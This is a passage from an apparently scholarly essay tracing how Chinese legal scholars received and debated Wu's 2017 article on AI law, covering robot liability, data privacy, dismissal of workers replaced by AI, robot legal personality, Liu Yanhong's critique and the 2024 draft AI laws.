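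Robots in factories and warehouses raise the same difficulty, but there is no traffic code to apply to them. Li (2026), in *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*, reports that Wang Jiangqiao, a member of the adjudication committee of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, outlined "layered liability" in June 2026 for harm that AI-powered robots cause. The term suggests dividing responsibility among the people involved instead of looking for a single culprit, which is close to what Wu wanted in 2012. Wang's outline is a useful guide to how a court in a city with many robot companies may reason, but it is neither a statute nor a judgment.

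Any such scheme will have to deal with the different liability rules for chatbots and robots. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault, and failed. A robot is a product, and its producer is liable for defects even if it was not at fault. The same model might run in both. If a warehouse worker climbs a shelf on the model's advice that it is safe, and the shelf collapses, the worker's chances of compensation could depend on whether the advice came from a chatbot or a robot. Old rules and new local ones now cover much of this area, but no national rule settles how the companies should share liability.

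### What happens to privacy and personal data?

A care robot that films an old man's flat all day also films his visitors, who never agreed to be filmed. Wu places this problem under the law of personality rights, which protects a person's dignity, image and private life. In 2017 that law could deal with a neighbour who published a secret, but it was much less useful against a company that collected thousands of harmless details about someone and worked out from them that the person was ill.

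China has made new rules in this area. The Civil Code has a separate book on personality rights, and the Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. Shen and Liu, in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, read these together with the Data Security Law and the E-Commerce Law as a framework for controlling algorithms. The robot's maker needs consent or another legal ground to use the recordings, and must assess the effects before using them for automated decisions. If a decision made only by a machine seriously affects someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse the decision. A company that causes harm by mishandling data is liable unless it proves it was not at fault. Since June 2025, separate measures have also barred businesses from making facial recognition the only way to verify identity where another method would work.

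The courts have enforced personality rights more vigorously than copyright. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actor after companies used her recordings to build a synthetic voice. She had sold the rights in the recordings, but the court held that the sale did not include permission to imitate her voice.

Deletion is harder because the old man's visitor can ask the company to erase a recording, but a model trained on it may keep some trace that nobody can locate. Where erasure is technically difficult, the statute requires the company to stop all processing except storage and security. If this rule were applied strictly to a trained model, the company would have to switch the model off for everyone because one visitor objected, and a court seems unlikely to order that.

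### What happens to workers whom machines replace?

Labour law is the last field Wu surveys, and the one where the legislature has done the least. An employer in China may end an employment contract, with notice and severance pay, if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Lawmakers had in mind events such as a relocation or merger. It was unclear whether buying software that does the job more cheaply would count.

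In a case that the Beijing labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a long-serving employee after it automated its manual collection of map data and closed the department. They reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI in order to compete, so it could not pass the ordinary risk of that choice to its staff by calling it an outside event. They said it should first have offered retraining or another suitable post. A Hangzhou court took the same view of a company that dismissed a quality supervisor after AI took over the work. The supervisor had refused a new job that cut monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000.

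These rulings stretch the old law far in workers' favour, but the same statute lists major technological innovation among the grounds for mass redundancies. An employer may therefore have a legal ground for dismissing twenty people because of AI but not for dismissing one, which would be a strange result. It would still have to consult the twenty or their union and report to the labour authorities.

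Dismissal law can slow the loss of existing jobs and make employers pay for it, but it does not help someone whom a company never hires. A graduate looking for a first job in map data has no contract to enforce, and would have to look to education, social insurance and public spending for help. The philosopher Sun Weiping (2020), in *人工智能与人的"新异化"* (AI and the "New Alienation" of Human Beings), warned of a class of "digital poor" who gradually lose the chance to work at all.

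## What Chinese legal scholars took from the article and what they rejected

There is no reliable dated count of the later works that cite Wu's article. Wuhan University Library (2020), in *网络法领域论著分析* (An Analysis of Writings on Internet Law), searched the main databases on 16 December 2020 and found 3,786 papers on internet law in leading Chinese journals, with growth speeding up after 2015. Its list of influential Chinese papers gives no citation figures and starts in 2019, too late to include Wu's 2017 article. The list includes later work by Ma Changshan and Liu Yanhong. The survey mentions Wu only as the author of a 2020 book on intellectual property.

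Even an exact citation count would not show how many scholars accepted Wu's argument, because it would count those who build on it, reject it or mention it in passing equally. An early article in a fast-growing field is also cited partly because later authors need a footnote to show that a debate exists.

### Seven articles that cite Wu

Footnotes are more informative. The ones that matter here are by Zhang and Li, Sun, Ma, Shi and Zhang Shouwen, all mentioned above, and by Wang Liming and Feng Jie. Wang Liming (2018), a leading civil law scholar at Renmin University, surveyed the problems AI raises for private law in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* (New Challenges to Civil Law Scholarship in the Age of AI). Feng Jie (2019), a legal theorist at Tianjin University of Commerce, dealt only with legal personality in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* (Jurisprudential Reflections on the Status of AI as a Legal Subject).

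| Author | Point taken from Wu | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li | Law should guard against even small dangers; robots should not have legal personality | Agree with both |
| Sun | The programme of safety, ethics and control; the status of robots under human control | Reports the first, reinterprets the second |
| Ma | The line between persons and things; the call for a new system of norms | Thinks the line is giving way; endorses the call |
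| Feng | Robots should not have legal personality | Agrees, for different reasons |
| Shi | A robot lacks the human qualities behind a company | Rejects the argument |
| Zhang Shouwen | Scholars are already debating personality and liability; AI threatens certain human interests | Mentions both in passing |
| Wang Liming | AI needs rules against the illegal collection, leaking and sale of data | Agrees in passing |

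Seven articles from two years are a small sample, and they were easy to find because they cite Wu. They do show that some scholars of private law, economic law and legal theory read his article soon after it was published.

Only Zhang and Li come close to adopting Wu's framework. Like him, they treat safety as the core value of the law, and they give it as one reason for refusing robots legal personality. However, their footnotes cite pages 5 and 20 of his article, which they themselves list as running from page 128 to page 136. They may have used another copy or been careless, so their agreement with Wu does not necessarily mean that they read him closely.

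Sun gives the fullest summary of Wu's programme, in which the government would issue a national development strategy as soon as possible, then draw up a charter of robot ethics in good time, and finally pass a special law on robots when the moment was right. The 2017 Development Plan made the first recommendation out of date almost at once. Sun doesn't develop the programme further, and uses it mainly to show that AI has become a real legal problem before turning to legal personality.

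More surprisingly, Ma draws on the article while arguing that robots will inevitably become legal subjects, a reform that Wu doubted. Ma quotes Wu's statement of the traditional rule that anything other than a person, lacking mind and will, is a thing, but argues that this division is breaking down. Ma also quotes with approval Wu's call for social norms that would help AI develop in a healthy and orderly way, a call general enough to support almost any reform.

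### Ideas that were already in circulation

Similar ideas are weaker evidence of Wu's influence than footnotes, because many people were writing about AI in 2017. Zhang Shouwen reasonably credits Wu with the view that AI threatens life and health, dignity and privacy, and safety and freedom, but Wu probably did not originate this list. In March 2017, the commentary in the Beijing Youth Daily warned of harm to life and health, dignity and privacy, and freedom, in nearly the same words and order. The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 had named much the same interests, so both Wu and the newspaper may have taken the list from there.

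The commentary had also raised questions of legal status, responsibility and personal data, so a scholar who took them up in 2018 could have found them outside the law journals.

It is harder to tell whether Wang Liming drew on Wu. His survey also covers personality, privacy, copyright and liability, and he agrees that robots should not be civil subjects for now. But he cites Wu only on data. He denies robots personality because their algorithms determine what they do and because existing law can already make their creators or managers pay. According to a footnote in Ma, Wang had also published a newspaper article on AI's challenge to civil law in September 2017, at about the time Wu's article came out. They probably reached similar conclusions separately, since both started from the same civil law.

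According to the references in Shi and Feng, the issue of *Science of Law* that carried Wu's article also included articles on civil liability for self-driving cars and robots, and on copyright in what AI produces. Writers who wanted a detailed treatment of either subject could turn to those. This may be why later authors cite Wu mostly for legal personality and for risk in general, although his survey covered much more.

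### Should a robot be a legal person?

By 2018 Sun had listed ten positions on the legal personality of robots. Some scholars wanted to give robots a limited personality backed by compulsory insurance, and others proposed a lower grade of personality with a public register. At the opposite extreme, Hao Tiechuan compared AI to the Monkey King of Chinese legend, and human beings to the Buddha and the monk who keep him in check.

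Sun called Wu's position the "control" view because Wu, in arguing against legal personality for robots, had written that robots under the control of civil subjects could not yet have independent status. Sun took this to mean that a robot outside human control might qualify. Wu's "not yet" (尚) suggests this reading, but it does not strictly follow, since such a robot might fail to qualify for some other reason. Sun then built the idea into a sequence in which the law would treat robots first as tools, then as holders of a few particular rights as human control loosened, and perhaps eventually as fictional persons. Copyright might be among the first of those rights, although in practice the work would then belong to the public.

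The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi also denied legal personality to robots under human control, in a submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright. The resemblance to Wu's position alone is weak evidence that Xiaomi took it from him. Scholars who simply regarded robots as tools had reached the same conclusion, and Sun's survey had spread Wu's own sentence more widely.

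Shi makes the best case for legal personality, attacking the claim that a legal subject needs a human mind and spirit. A newborn baby cannot reason or make a contract, but is a civil subject from birth. Shi adds that the law could give robots legal personality for practical reasons, as it does with companies, without implying that they are the moral equals of humans.

Under Shi's scheme, the robot would be a limited kind of subject but would still belong to someone. Before it left the factory, compulsory insurance would provide a fund for anyone it injured, rather like a company's registered capital. The owner would hold the robot's earnings, but these would also be available to pay for harm it caused, after the insurance had paid. The owner could buy a new policy after a payout. If no insurer would sell one, the robot would have to stop taking part in civil activities, and an owner who let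 it continue uninsured would be jointly liable for everything it did.

Feng makes the best case against treating robots as legal subjects. Feng argues that a legal subject must be able to understand and respond to rights and duties, and that the law must have good reason to give it some. A company meets the first condition through the people who run it, because the law treats what they do in its name as the company's own act. Nobody acts for a robot in this way. An advanced robot acts by itself, and the law then has to decide which human should answer for the result.

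In this respect Feng thinks a robot is more like a chimpanzee, which can learn that taking another animal's banana leads to punishment but cannot understand that taking it is wrong. A robot may learn to avoid penalized acts without grasping that it has a duty to avoid them. Feng cites a New York court that refused in 2015 to treat two chimpanzees as persons entitled to challenge their detention, because they could not bear legal duties.

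Shi's point about the baby is a possible objection to this part of the argument, since a baby doesn't understand duties either. Feng can reply that a guardian acts for the baby, but a legislature could also appoint someone to act for a robot, which would make the difference much smaller.

Feng's second condition is harder to meet. Feng considers three sources of money to compensate people harmed by a robot: those who make, own or use it; a compensation fund; and compulsory insurance. All three can work while the law treats the robot as a thing, just as a car can be insured without being a person. Legal personality could leave victims worse off. Feng imagines a dog owner who sets aside a small sum as the dog's "own" property, then tells a neighbour the dog has bitten that there is nothing more to claim.

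Separate liability for robots is therefore useful only if it achieves something that insurance cannot. It is useful for companies because people are more willing to invest when they can lose only what they put in, and because creditors know which assets they can claim. A robot manufacturer can already get this protection by forming a company. Shi's scheme relies mainly on insurance, and legal personality adds little to it. Shi largely accepts this, concluding that personality is possible but not urgent because existing law can still deal with copyright and driverless cars.

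Feng and Shi thus give legislators similar advice for now, although they disagree about what a person is. Feng's denial also goes further than Wu's because it covers advanced robots that act on their own, a case Wu's wording appeared to leave open.

### Liu Yanhong's attack

Liu thought much of this debate should never have taken place. Liu accused legal scholars who wrote about AI of labelling things "AI" that were not AI, inventing problems, and offering policy advice instead of legal doctrine (the systematic interpretation of existing rules).

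Liu gave the example of some criminal lawyers who had discussed theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China's first cash machine dates from 1987. Others began their discussions with a robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in 2015. Liu replied that it was an ordinary automatic machine running its routine, and that by this reasoning a tractor accident would also belong to AI law. She dismissed Sophia, the talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in October 2017, as a publicity stunt from which lawyers had nothing to learn.

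Liu was equally scornful of proposals to punish robots by deleting their data, changing their programs or destroying them. Repair shops routinely do all of these things to electronic goods without a criminal conviction. She considered a robot even less suitable for criminal punishment than an ant, because a robot cannot feel the punishment.

Liu does not name Wu in her text or her 23 footnotes, and some of her charges fit him better than others. He cannot have relied on Sophia's citizenship, because his article came out before the robot received it. The two largely agree on legal personality. Liu argues that an AI system cannot hold rights and bear duties as a coherent whole, and that people would still pay for insurance for the harm it causes. Her third charge does apply to Wu, because his strategy, ethics charter and special law are all policy proposals.

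The first two charges are more damaging to some of the scholars who cited him, because anyone who wants the law to prepare for dangerous machines should at least check reports of what the machines did. Wang Liming, Feng, Zhang and Li all mention the Volkswagen accident as an example of what AI can do. Sun reports as fact that a chess-playing robot electrocuted a Soviet champion in 1989 after losing to him, a story that came from an American tabloid.

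Sun had nevertheless made a good case for this kind of research the year before Liu's article, in the same journal, 东方法学 (Oriental Law). Sun agreed that China was not ready to legislate on robot personality, and thought a legislature should wait until it understands a problem. But Sun argued that scholars should begin once the problem exists or they can reasonably foresee it, because otherwise the legislature will have nothing to draw on. This argument justifies studying driverless cars before they are common. It is less helpful for deciding which predictions are worth studying, and Liu could fairly answer that someone with enough imagination can foresee almost anything.

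Shi replied to Liu and conceded part of her argument. Shi wrote that legal research should deal with the limited AI that exists, and that it would be foolish for humans to draft laws for a superior intelligence with a will of its own. But Shi argued that copyright in AI output, liability for self-driving cars and privacy protection were real questions, and that the first two were difficult both for interpreting existing law and for drafting legislation.

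Later events partly support both of them. Liu called copyright protection for AI output a false problem, arguing that a machine has no feelings to express, so its output is not a work. But the problem was real, as the Beijing Internet Court had faced it in the Feilin case some months before her article appeared. The courts have since decided such cases by looking for an original human contribution, so Liu was largely right that judges could handle the problem with the concepts they had. Her method has also been useful on legal personality, where the courts have applied the existing list of civil subjects.

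### From robots to data and models

The scholars who cited Wu were already shifting their attention away from robots in 2018. Wang Liming devoted a separate part of his survey to property in data. AI systems process data from individuals, companies and public bodies into new data that may itself be valuable. Civil law's division of property into movable and immovable things gave little help in deciding who owned this new data. Wang also thought the openness and fairness of algorithms was a central problem that had received too little attention.

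Ma went further and made data, code and algorithms the main subject. One of Ma's examples is Colorado's welfare system. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers from private companies put more than 900 incorrect rules into its software, and thousands of people were treated unfairly as a result. The victims needed someone to check how the programmers had turned the law into code. Deciding whether robots have legal personality would not have helped them, because no robot was involved.

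The scholars' draft AI laws of 2024 continue in this direction. A group of professors from several universities circulated one in March, and a team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a new version of another in April. Both place duties on the people and organisations that develop, provide or use AI, without making AI systems legal subjects. Wu's side in effect won the argument over legal personality, although the drafters could have reached the same result without his reasons, because regulating a company is simpler than creating a new kind of legal person.

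The drafts still cover safety, ethics, liability, personal data and intellectual property. The method has changed most. The professors' draft reserves extra duties for "critical" AI, and the Academy's draft requires a permit for AI products and services on a "negative list". The Academy's drafters could easily have borrowed this device from the rules on foreign investment, where Chinese regulators had already used it. So although Zhang and Li had used the same term in 2018 for their restricted and forbidden classes, it is weak evidence that Wu influenced the Academy's draft through them.

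The drafts also cover access to computing power, the treatment of open-source developers and the use of copyrighted material to train models, issues that hardly arise if one starts from a robot in a house or a factory. By 2026 the legislative debate had shifted to whether an AI law should make trust its main purpose and whether a list of risks is a sound basis for legislation. The second question bears on Wu's 2017 article, which started from risk. People drafting the law no longer treat whether a robot can be a person as a main question.
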